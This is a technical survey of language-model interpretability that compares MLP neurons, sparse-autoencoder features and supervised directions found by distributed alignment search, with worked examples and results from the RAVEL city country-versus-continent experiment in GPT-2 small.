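There is also a reason to expect more superposition in the residual stream than in the MLP blocks. GPT-2 small has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 MLP neurons, and each adds its own output vector to a stream with 768 dimensions. At most 768 of those vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so the rest must overlap with them. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical model but not in its MLP neurons. One reason is that the stream needs compression much more. Another is that superposition everywhere would cause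 too much interference, which the model probably lacks the spare capacity to correct. Linsefors also cites work by the interpretability company Goodfire, which split a model's weights into components and found fewer active MLP components than MLP neurons. This is an argument about what to expect, not a measurement. If it is right, a researcher could use SAE features to describe the stream and neurons to describe the MLP blocks without contradiction.

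A result about one kind of neuron does not carry over to the other, so the successes of MLP neurons described below are not evidence for treating residual-stream coordinates as basic units.

### Circuits made of MLP neurons

Marks and colleagues found that circuits of neurons had to be many times larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that such comparisons had measured neurons in the wrong place, using the coordinates of the MLP block's output, the vector that the block adds to the stream. Like the stream, this vector has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues instead used the MLP activations, the numbers aᵢ in the formula above.

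If only one neuron in the block is relevant to some behaviour, a circuit of MLP activations can include it as one unit. But that neuron's output vector generally has a nonzero entry at every coordinate, so a circuit of output coordinates needs a large share of them to pass on the same contribution. The MLP output has 4,096 coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the study.

The task was again subject-verb agreement. For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to select a circuit and 40 to test it. Like Marks and colleagues, they measured the circuit's faithfulness. They also measured its completeness by averaging out the circuit and checking how much of the behaviour remained. A good circuit scores near 1 on faithfulness and near 0 on completeness.

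Switching from MLP outputs to MLP activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits, but a better way of scoring units closed the gap. Marks and colleagues had averaged gradients over ten steps, which can be noisy in a deep model. Arora and colleagues used relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one gradient. RelP holds certain parts of the computation at the values they have on the current sentence: how much each token attends to the others, the scaling factors in the normalisation steps, and part of the MLP's nonlinear function. This makes the rest of the computation much closer to linear. Both methods estimate a unit's effect by multiplying its change by the gradient, and this estimate is exact for a linear function.

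One complication comes from the design of recent models. Llama's MLP blocks are gated, meaning that each neuron multiplies two readings of the hidden state, g and u:

a = g × σ(g) × u

Here σ(g) is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with g. If g = 3 and u = 2, then σ(g) is about 0.95 and a is about 5.7. RelP treats σ(g) as a constant. An ordinary gradient calculation would then assign 5.7 to g and another 5.7 to u, for a total of 11.4, which is twice a, so RelP halves the gradient at each such product. These changes affect only the scores, and Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

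Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons. With RelP, about 200 of them gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and around 100 were enough to control the choice of verb, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two units. The neurons matched SAEs that other researchers had trained on the same model's MLP outputs, even though the SAE circuits could include reconstruction errors as units. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the neurons nearly matched the SAEs.

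So the large advantage that Marks and colleagues reported for features came mostly from their choice of neurons and scoring method. But the 200 neurons in the new result account only for what the MLP blocks contribute to the choice of verb, because everything else in the model, including attention, keeps running normally when MLP neurons are the candidates.

A small circuit can also be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues looked up existing machine-written descriptions for a circuit of 500 neurons. Some of the neurons tracked grammatical number, including one in layer 17 that fired on plural nouns in several languages. But the descriptions often didn't mention this. For example, one neuron's negative activations responded to plural subjects in English, but were labeled "direct references to objects or concepts".

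### Steering the capital of Texas

In their second experiment, Arora and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions that require two steps, such as asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and looked for those steps in the model's neurons. Anthropic had already studied this task in one of its own models with cross-layer transcoders and found separate groups of features for the steps.

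For the Dallas question, RelP picked out 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which they called "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in the way the group's name suggested. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

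One neuron in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group, had a consistent effect across 50 such questions. In most of them, changing its strength was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. For this neuron, a label predicted a causal effect without the use of an SAE.

The 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because they were easy to interpret. Arora and colleagues acknowledged that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Multiplying an activation is also a weaker test than an interchange intervention. It shows that the "Texas" neurons affect which state the model represents, but not that they would produce "Sacramento" if their activations were replaced with those from a question about Los Angeles.

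### What counts as one job

The strongest claim that neurons are readable comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire. Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for superposition in the image classifier Inception v1, and now argues that the field misread it. Cammarata retrained the network with more modern design choices but the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

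The main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with gated MLP blocks. In such a block, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. In the example above, changing u from 2 to −2 changes the activation from 5.7 to −5.7, so the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately. In the audit, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

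These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates more weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity arises this way, as neurons learn to respond to related concepts. This may well be how neurons develop, but a researcher who wants to remove the Titanic concept without affecting steam engines still has two concepts in one unit. Cammarata accepts that the percentage changes with the thresholds, especially the cutoff for weak activations, and treats it as a rough guide.

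Some evidence supports using activation strength as the dividing line. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. If weak activations contribute so little, it is reasonable to describe a neuron mainly by its strong ones.

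Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's firings by the circuits they took part in, instead of by how similar the texts looked. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that accounted for nearly all of the effect, although some were still polysemantic. They also ablated a neuron and then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from a written description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. This test is better evidence than a match between a label and text, because it measures whether the description captures what the model uses.

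A description can still fail on text unlike the text it came from. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the two Goodfire pieces, points out that one reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate its behaviour in new situations.

It is unclear how much of this applies to GPT-2 small. Its MLP blocks have no gate, and GELU never returns a value below about −0.17, so its neurons have no real negative pole to separate. The closest earlier evidence is a discouraging result from 2023, when an OpenAI project that Cammarata started tried to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the same family. It found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the improvement since then to both better tools and newer models. If it came mostly from better tools, GPT-2 small's neurons may be more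 interpretable than they seemed, but if it came mostly from newer models, the case for neurons is weak in GPT-2 small.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked what each neuron contributes to the output, rather than which inputs activate it. A neuron may fire on many kinds of text, but whenever it fires it adds a multiple of the same output vector. Their main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but it promotes the token "John" in both cases.

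To read output vectors, they used the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, computing it involves nudging the residual stream at some layer, measuring how the final layer changes in response, and averaging this over many prompts. This gives a matrix that maps a direction at that layer to the tokens it tends to promote.

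Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This answers the worry that one cannot compare neurons in different layers because each layer represents concepts in its own way.

The 1% figure suggests that we can usually give each neuron a single role when we explain one particular answer. It does not show that a neuron has the same role in every answer, or that we can change the neuron and affect only one thing. Switching off the "John" neuron to study the Gospel would also weaken the answer about password cracking, so the neuron is not a unit for either fact, though it might count as one for the word "John".

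### Concepts without a neuron of their own

Facts in general seem to involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable. An advocate of SAE features can accept this and reply that, if a concept takes dozens of neurons, the useful unit is their combination, which someone still has to find.

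Some narrow concepts seem to have no neuron. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared MLP neurons with the features of transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they chose the best-matching neuron and the best-matching transcoder feature, then checked whether the text that activated each one most strongly contained the phrase. The text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in almost none for neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, however, neurons matched 20.1% of the phrases, perhaps because it has many more neurons than an ordinary model and so more room for specific ones.

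Their other results are more favourable to neurons. In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many features were close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. These copies made up around half of all feature activations in late layers, but there were few in early layers. The copies typically fired about a third as often as the neurons they matched. This fits another of their findings, that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but clearly harder over their full range. So part of what a learned dictionary adds may be a higher threshold on the model's existing neurons.

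They also replaced MLP blocks with only their most active neurons, around 50 per layer. This worked badly until they trained a single linear correction. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, even though the corrected version reproduced the blocks' outputs less accurately. This suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not matter to the model's predictions. Neurons also lose some of their practical advantage when a researcher wants a short list of them, because keeping the list accurate took some training.

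The number of neurons needed depends on what is being explained. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many of the most active neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure Tigges and colleagues had reported. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Arora and colleagues could use just 200 because they were explaining one choice between two verbs, not everything the model predicts.

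In the same study, inneratom-ai questioned part of the evidence from mixture-of-experts models. In two of them, expert neurons looked selective largely because each expert receives only certain kinds of token. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

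Neurons already compete with some trained methods on practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons based on the text that activated them, their machine-written descriptions and their J-lens readings. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

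## The case for directions learned with supervision

With SAE features and neurons, the researcher starts with the units and then works out what each one means. In the supervised approach, the researcher instead starts with a named concept, states how the model's output should change if that concept changed, and searches the hidden state for a part whose replacement has that effect.

### Causal abstraction

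The standard behind this approach comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated system. The simple model is a short program whose intermediate steps one can change by hand. For questions about cities, it might be:

city → country → answer to "which country?"

city → continent → answer to "which continent?"

The researcher pairs each variable in the program with some part of the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines the program as an abstraction of the network under this pairing if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing its paired part. Trained networks rarely match a program perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer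 the program predicts.

The choice of program matters because it determines which unit counts as correct. In the program above, setting Paris's country to Japan leaves its continent as Europe. If GPT-2 small instead computed the continent from the country, the same change should also change the continent to Asia, and a unit that left the continent unchanged would be the wrong one.

A mediator is a part of the network that carries a concept's effect from the input to the output. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, gives the example of scurvy among sailors. Food affects the risk of scurvy through the vitamin C it provides, so vitamin C is the mediator. This effect would vanish if the food changed but the vitamin C intake did not. In GPT-2 small, the prompt corresponds to the food and the answer to the scurvy.

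On this view, a unit is justified if swapping it has the effect that a stated causal model predicts. This test does not favour supervised directions by definition. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes SAEs, binary masks and supervised directions within the same framework, so researchers can judge all three by the same swaps.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for mediators that do not line up with neurons. Earlier researchers had to guess which group of neurons carried a variable, or try many groups in turn. DAS instead learns a new set of axes for the hidden state.

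The axes are the rows of an orthogonal matrix R, which means that each row has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. Multiplying a hidden state h by R gives its coordinates along the new axes. Multiplying the result by the transpose Rᵀ gives back exactly h, so DAS has no reconstruction error. Training repeats the following steps over many pairs of prompts:

1. Run the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, and record the hidden states h_b and h_s at the same layer and at the city's token.
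2. Multiply both by R.
3. Replace the chosen coordinates of Rh_b with those of Rh_s.
4. Multiply the result by Rᵀ, put it back into the base run and let the remaining layers finish.
5. Adjust R so that the answer the causal model predicts becomes more probable.

In symbols, let the mask m have a 1 for each chosen coordinate and a 0 for every other, and let ⊙ mean multiplying entry by entry:

h′ = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ⊙ Rh_b + m ⊙ Rh_s]

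L = −ln p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability the model assigns to the expected answer y when it runs with h′. When the swap is meant to replace Paris's country with Tokyo's in a prompt about Paris, y is "Japan" if the prompt asks for the country and "Europe" if it asks for the continent. The cross-entropy loss L is 2.30 when p(y) is 0.1 and 0.22 when p(y) is 0.8.

Training changes the orthogonal matrix R but not the weights of GPT-2 small. For a hidden state of 768 numbers, R has 294,528 free parameters. In the experiments on cities, Chaudhary and Geiger learned the mask at the same time as R, so training also determined how many coordinates to swap.

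Unlike DAS, a linear probe (a classifier that predicts a concept from the hidden state) can succeed with a direction that no later layer uses. Swapping along such a direction doesn't change the model's output, so it cannot lower the DAS loss.

### Why the axes matter

Suppose a hidden state has two entries and stores a city's country along (1, 1)/√2 and its continent along (1, −1)/√2. The base has a country value of 2 and a continent value of 0, so its hidden state is 2 × (1, 1)/√2 ≈ (1.41, 1.41). The source has a country value of 0 and a continent value of 2, so its hidden state is approximately (1.41, −1.41).

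| What is swapped into the base | Hidden state afterwards | Country | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1.41, 1.41) | 2 | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1.41, 1.41) | 2 | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (1.41, −1.41) | 0 | 2 |
| Both coordinates | (1.41, −1.41) | 0 | 2 |
| Rotated country coordinate | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The first coordinate is the same in both prompts, so swapping it does nothing. Swapping the second turns the base prompt's hidden state into the source prompt's and changes both facts. No swap of the original coordinates changes only the country.

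Now let the rows of R be the two directions that store the facts. Then Rh_b = (2, 0) and Rh_s = (0, 2). Replacing the first entry of Rh_b with the first entry of Rh_s gives (0, 0), and multiplying by Rᵀ still gives (0, 0). The country now has the source's value, and the continent still has the base's.

An SAE could do this too if its features had these two decoder directions. Chaudhary and Geiger likewise point out that where DAS succeeds in GPT-2 small, a set of linear features exists that would do equally well, and that the open question is whether SAE training finds it.

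### What DAS found in other networks

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network they had trained to compare two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their program first checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. DAS found directions for these two variables in the network's first layer with up to 100% accuracy, while the best match using whole neurons reached 73%.

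They also tried a program whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object. In that layer, DAS got no higher than 52%, compared with 50% for chance. So a wrong hypothesis can still fail, even though DAS optimises for success.

In their second experiment, they found a subspace in BERT, an older language model, that seemed to carry whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Swapping it gave the predicted answer every time. But a second search split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts that carried the identities of the two words, so a unit can pass the swap test and still have simpler parts.

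In GPT-2 small, DAS separated a city's country from its continent with a score of about 95%, far above the scores for SAE features and residual-stream coordinates. Chaudhary and Geiger called DAS a "skyline", an upper reference point for the other methods. Critics have raised two objections to supervised directions, and both affect how to interpret the gap between DAS and the other methods.

### Effects the model does not normally produce

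A search that rewards a change in the output may find a way to cause the change that the model itself never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, called this an interpretability illusion and showed how it works in a tiny network. The network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

so that y = x. The third number carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected, because the output ignores it. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output but is always 0.

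Suppose the base has x = 1, the source has x = 5, and we swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected number with the dormant one. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped the third number. The swap does this by moving part of the prompts' difference in the disconnected number into the dormant one, which the network never uses.

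Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers read it. Wang and colleagues had found that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained DAS on that block's activations, and separately on the residual stream after the layer. In the table, a reduction of 100% means that the model favors neither name on average.

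| What is swapped | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in those activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

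An MLP block maps 3,072 activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on anything later. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on those dimensions. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect can hardly be evidence of anything the block had learned.

The residual-stream direction did much better. Every part of the stream is connected to some later component, so for this check they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on three of the heads that read the signal. The direction was also close to the one that most shifts those heads' attention between the names, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They concluded that DAS can find both real and illusory units. They advised running it in the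 residual stream, through which all updates to a token must pass, and checking the result by other means.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the inventors of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued, among other things, that the correct direction in the tiny network, (0, 0, 1), would also fail the test. It too has a disconnected part, because moving along (0, −1, 2) does not change the output. After they removed that part, swapping along the remaining (0, 0.4, 0.2) moved the output from 1 to only 1.8.

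This calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. An ordinary swap along a direction requires rescaling it to length 1, which moves the output all the way to 5. Rescaling what remains of the illusory direction has the same effect, because both remainders point along (0, 2, 1). The test therefore cannot single out the right direction in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the distinction between the real and illusory directions is artificial in this network, since rotating the three hidden numbers can make the illusory direction play the role of the real one.

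In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues pointed out that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, though the model gets 91.6% of them right. They would have counted this as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues preferred to measure the shift in preference, because several components often contribute to the same task, and three that each remove half of the preference would together flip the answer. Both positions are reasonable, but the disagreement matters little for the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an accuracy of about 70%.

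Wu and colleagues also criticised an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may simply produce the source's answer. Wu and colleagues recommended training on many examples and testing on others. The same advice applies to the city experiments, in which Chaudhary and Geiger built 3,200 swaps from only 40 cities and split them at random. A city in the test set would usually have appeared in training in other pairs, so their DAS score could partly reflect memorisation of particular cities.

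### When a part does more than the whole

Even in the residual stream, the DAS direction reduced the preference for the right name by more than swapping the entire stream did. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) traced most of this pattern to the training objective.

The earlier example with two entries shows how this can happen. Swapping the whole hidden state lowers the country value from 2 to 0. Swapping along (0.38, 0.92) lowers it to −0.41, but also raises the continent value from 0 to 1. An objective that always rewards a larger change in the country value would score this direction above the true country direction. Cross-entropy is similar, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of "Japan" rises from 0.8 to 0.99, even though "Japan" is already the top answer.

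Prompts about the continent help correct this. If the objective gives equal weight to lowering the country value and not raising the continent value, the best direction in the example is exactly the country direction, (1, 1)/√2.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with swapping the whole hidden state at 18,221 places in six small models, including GPT-2 small. A single DAS direction trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state swap at 16,489 of these places. At 4,300 places, it changed the output even though swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole-state swap, most of the excess disappeared.

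Accuracy does not always show when DAS has a larger effect than the whole-state swap. If the swap gets every example right, DAS cannot score higher, even if it pushes the output further. If the swap gets some examples wrong, DAS's inflated effect can produce extra correct answers, as it did at about half of the places where DAS had the larger effect.

This problem is probably limited for the cities. Chaudhary and Geiger used prompts about both the country and the continent, and DAS did not change the country more often than swapping most of the residual-stream coordinates did. Its advantage came from leaving the continent unchanged, which a larger push on the country would not explain.

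However, their conclusion that GPT-2 small has separate subspaces encoding the two facts goes somewhat further than the evidence. Their result shows that a linear edit at the city's token can control the facts separately. Showing that the model itself uses those subspaces would require further checks, like the ones on the name-position direction. An SAE that falls short of DAS may therefore be missing some control that is possible but that GPT-2 small never uses. DAS is also not a strict maximum, as Tanyel and Ayvaz mention a shared task in 2025 in which other methods beat it.

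### Concepts that nobody has named

The other objection is that DAS can only find what the researcher thinks to look for. It needs a named concept, prompts with expected answers, and a new training run for each concept and layer. An SAE produces thousands of candidates from one run without anyone naming a concept.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this difference explains why SAEs have had mixed results. In the tasks where SAEs did badly, the concept was specified in advance. In one study of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B. In another study, prompting and fine-tuning steered a model towards a chosen concept better than SAE features did.

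SAEs did well when the task was to find the relevant concepts, such as those that predict that readers will click on a headline, or those a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. An "unknown" concept in this sense can be an ordinary one. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know that it predicts clicks.

Peng and colleagues also explain why SAEs should be at a disadvantage with known concepts. A reconstruction cannot contain more information about a token than the original hidden state, so a classifier that reads the SAE has less information to use. They cite some more favourable results and do not claim that SAEs are useless for such tasks.

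Supervision can miss a distinction that nobody thought to test, as the sentences about Mary and John show. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find whether a name comes first or second, whereas the SAE features of Kissane and colleagues suggested that the relevant property is which side of "and" the name is on. The two descriptions always agree in a phrase like "Mary and John", so the same direction would have passed the swap test under either description. DAS could have distinguished the two only if someone had included sentences in which they disagree, and the idea of including such sentences came from the SAE features.

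SAEs can find concepts that nobody specified in advance, while supervised methods need known concepts. This difference supports using SAEs for discovery, but it is weaker support for the claim that their features are the basic units of causal analysis. If a model represents country and continent separately, and an SAE has found the model's units, then intervening on some set of its features should change one without changing the other, whether or not anyone named the two concepts before training.

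The objection does affect how to use DAS as a reference point. Chaudhary and Geiger used supervision to choose which SAE features and which residual-stream coordinates to swap, but only DAS also used it to learn the units. An SAE can therefore score below DAS and still be a good unsupervised method. The residual-stream coordinates are a fairer comparison because they were also selected with supervision but needed no additional training. If an SAE does not outperform them, there is no evidence that its dictionary is better for this purpose than the model's existing coordinates. The gap between those coordinates and DAS shows roughly how much room there is to improve on them.

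## Can features separate a city's country from its continent?

With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-2 small correctly places Paris in France and in Europe. If SAE features are the model's basic units, one set of them should encode the city's country and another its continent. A researcher could then edit the first set so that the model places Paris in Japan but still in Europe. Chaudhary and Geiger tested this in September 2024 with four public SAEs, comparing their features with residual-stream coordinates and with directions learned by DAS.

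### The RAVEL benchmark

The task comes from *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models), a benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024). The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with several attributes for each. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. For each attribute, an interpretability method has to find a part of the hidden state that carries that attribute and none of the others.

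The benchmark tests the chosen part with interchange interventions, copying its values from a run on a source city into a run on a base city. Cause is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value for the targeted attribute. Isolation is the share after which it still gives the base's value for the other attributes. The disentangle score is their average:

disentangle score = (cause + isolation) / 2

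Swapping nothing gets a perfect isolation score, and swapping the whole hidden state can get a perfect cause score. Averaging the two scores stops these trivial edits from getting a perfect overall score, but they can still score fairly well.

A low score can mean either that the method failed or that the model does not store the two attributes separately. Huang and colleagues allowed for the second possibility, noting that a city's country entails its continent but not the reverse. Chaudhary and Geiger therefore needed DAS to show that a linear edit can separate the two attributes in GPT-2 small.

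### Forty cities

Chaudhary and Geiger kept only cities whose names are a single token and whose country and continent GPT-2 small gets right, which left 40. To help the model, they began each prompt with five sentences such as "Toronto is a city in the country of Canada". The prompt then named the city being tested and left its country for the model to fill in. A second version did the same for continents.

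Forty cities make 1,600 ordered pairs of base and source if each city also pairs with itself. Chaudhary and Geiger built 1,600 interventions that target the country and 1,600 that target the continent. They randomly assigned 70% of these to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing, which gives about 320 test pairs for each target.

All the swaps take place at the city's token, in the residual stream after a chosen layer. Chaudhary and Geiger looked for layers where DAS did much better than the coordinates, because an SAE would have room to improve on the coordinates only in those layers. They found this gap in the early layers. DAS scored about 95% in the first seven, then declined as the model moved its information about the city to later tokens.

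Take Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source. The right answers are:

| Features copied from Tokyo into Paris | Prompt asks for | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Country | Japan |
| Country | Continent | Europe |
| Continent | Country | France |
| Continent | Continent | Asia |

These labels follow the paper's methods section. Its introduction reverses the last one, giving "Europe" as the correct output when the continent features come from Tokyo.

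### Learning which units to swap

Researchers still have to decide which of an SAE's tens of thousands of features count as country features. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the features and kept the ones it relied on. This may have hurt the SAEs' results, because a feature can predict the country without affecting the model's answer. Chaudhary and Geiger instead used differential binary masking to select features by their effect on the answer.

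The method gives each feature a learned number m. During a swap, the feature takes a value between its base value f_b and its source value f_s:

f = (1 − σ(m/T)) × f_b + σ(m/T) × f_s

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and T is a temperature. For an SAE, the procedure encodes both hidden states, mixes their features in this way, decodes the result and puts it into the base run. For residual-stream coordinates, it mixes the hidden states directly. Training adjusts m to make the right answer more probable, and T falls in equal steps from 10 to 0.1 over 20 passes through the data.

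Suppose a feature has the value 2 for Paris and 6 for Tokyo:

| | T = 10 | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value used if m = 0.5 | 4.05 | 4.49 | 5.97 |
| Value used if m = −0.5 | 3.95 | 3.51 | 2.03 |

A yes-or-no choice between Tokyo's value for the feature and Paris's would provide no gradient, so the method approaches one gradually. At first the model receives a nearly equal blend of the two values whatever m is, so small changes in m have smooth effects and training can follow the gradient. By the end, the feature has almost exactly Tokyo's value or almost exactly Paris's.

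The training data includes prompts about both the country and the continent, so the loss penalises a country mask as much for changing the continent as for failing to change the country. The loss does not penalise a mask for selecting too many features. The mask can therefore either select or leave out a feature that affects neither answer, which makes the number of swapped features a poor guide to how many the model needs.

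This has become a standard method. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of SAE evaluations, adopted it for the RAVEL test, with 7,000 training examples and 3,000 test examples.

### The scores

The four SAEs were OpenAI's top-k SAE, Bloom's standard SAE and two of Apollo's end-to-end SAEs. Apollo trained one of its two, "e2e", to preserve the model's final output, and the other, "e2e+ds", to also preserve the hidden states of later layers. Apollo released SAEs for only three layers, so Chaudhary and Geiger gave full results for two of these, layers 1 and 5 (counting from 0). The table shows the results, in percent, when the country is the target.

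| Units | Layer 1: country changes | Layer 1: continent stays | Layer 1: score | Layer 5: country changes | Layer 5: continent stays | Layer 5: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream coordinates | 96 | 46 | 71 | 97 | 49 | 73 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 98 | 91 | 94 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 88 | 53 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 79 | 48 | 64 |
| Apollo e2e SAE | 84 | 24 | 54 | 66 | 22 | 44 |
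| Apollo e2e+ds SAE | 86 | 33 | 59 | 66 | 22 | 44 |

DAS changes the country almost every time and nearly always leaves the continent unchanged. The coordinates and OpenAI's SAE features change the country about as reliably, at least at layer 1, but they leave the continent unchanged in only about half of cases. The other SAEs do worse on both counts. Chaudhary and Geiger report the same ordering at the other layers, with OpenAI's SAE matching the coordinates and the other SAEs falling below them.

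The results look similar when the continent is the target. The last two columns give the share of active units that each mask swapped at layer 1. For the SAEs, that share excludes the 97 to 98% of features that were inactive.

| Units, layer 1 | Score, country target | Score, continent target | Share swapped for country | Share swapped for continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream coordinates | 71 | 72 | 89% | 12% |
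| DAS | 94 | 96 | 76% | 21% |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 71% | 32% |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64% | 36% |
| Apollo e2e SAE | 54 | 52 | 70% | 32% |
| Apollo e2e+ds SAE | 59 | 57 | 67% | 33% |

The close match between the two targets follows almost entirely from the experiment's design, so it adds little as a replication. Copying Tokyo's country features into Paris gives a vector with Tokyo's country features and Paris's values for everything else. Starting from Tokyo and copying in everything from Paris except the country features gives the same vector. The experiment counts the first edit as a country swap with Paris as the base and the second as a continent swap with Tokyo as the base, but the right answers are "Japan" and "Europe" in both cases.

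So any mask that works for the country also works for the continent once its choices are reversed. The two runs can still differ slightly in what later tokens picked up from the city before the edited layer. The masks in the table are close to the reverse of each other, with 89% and 12% for the coordinates. We should therefore treat the two targets as two runs of the same test for each set of units.

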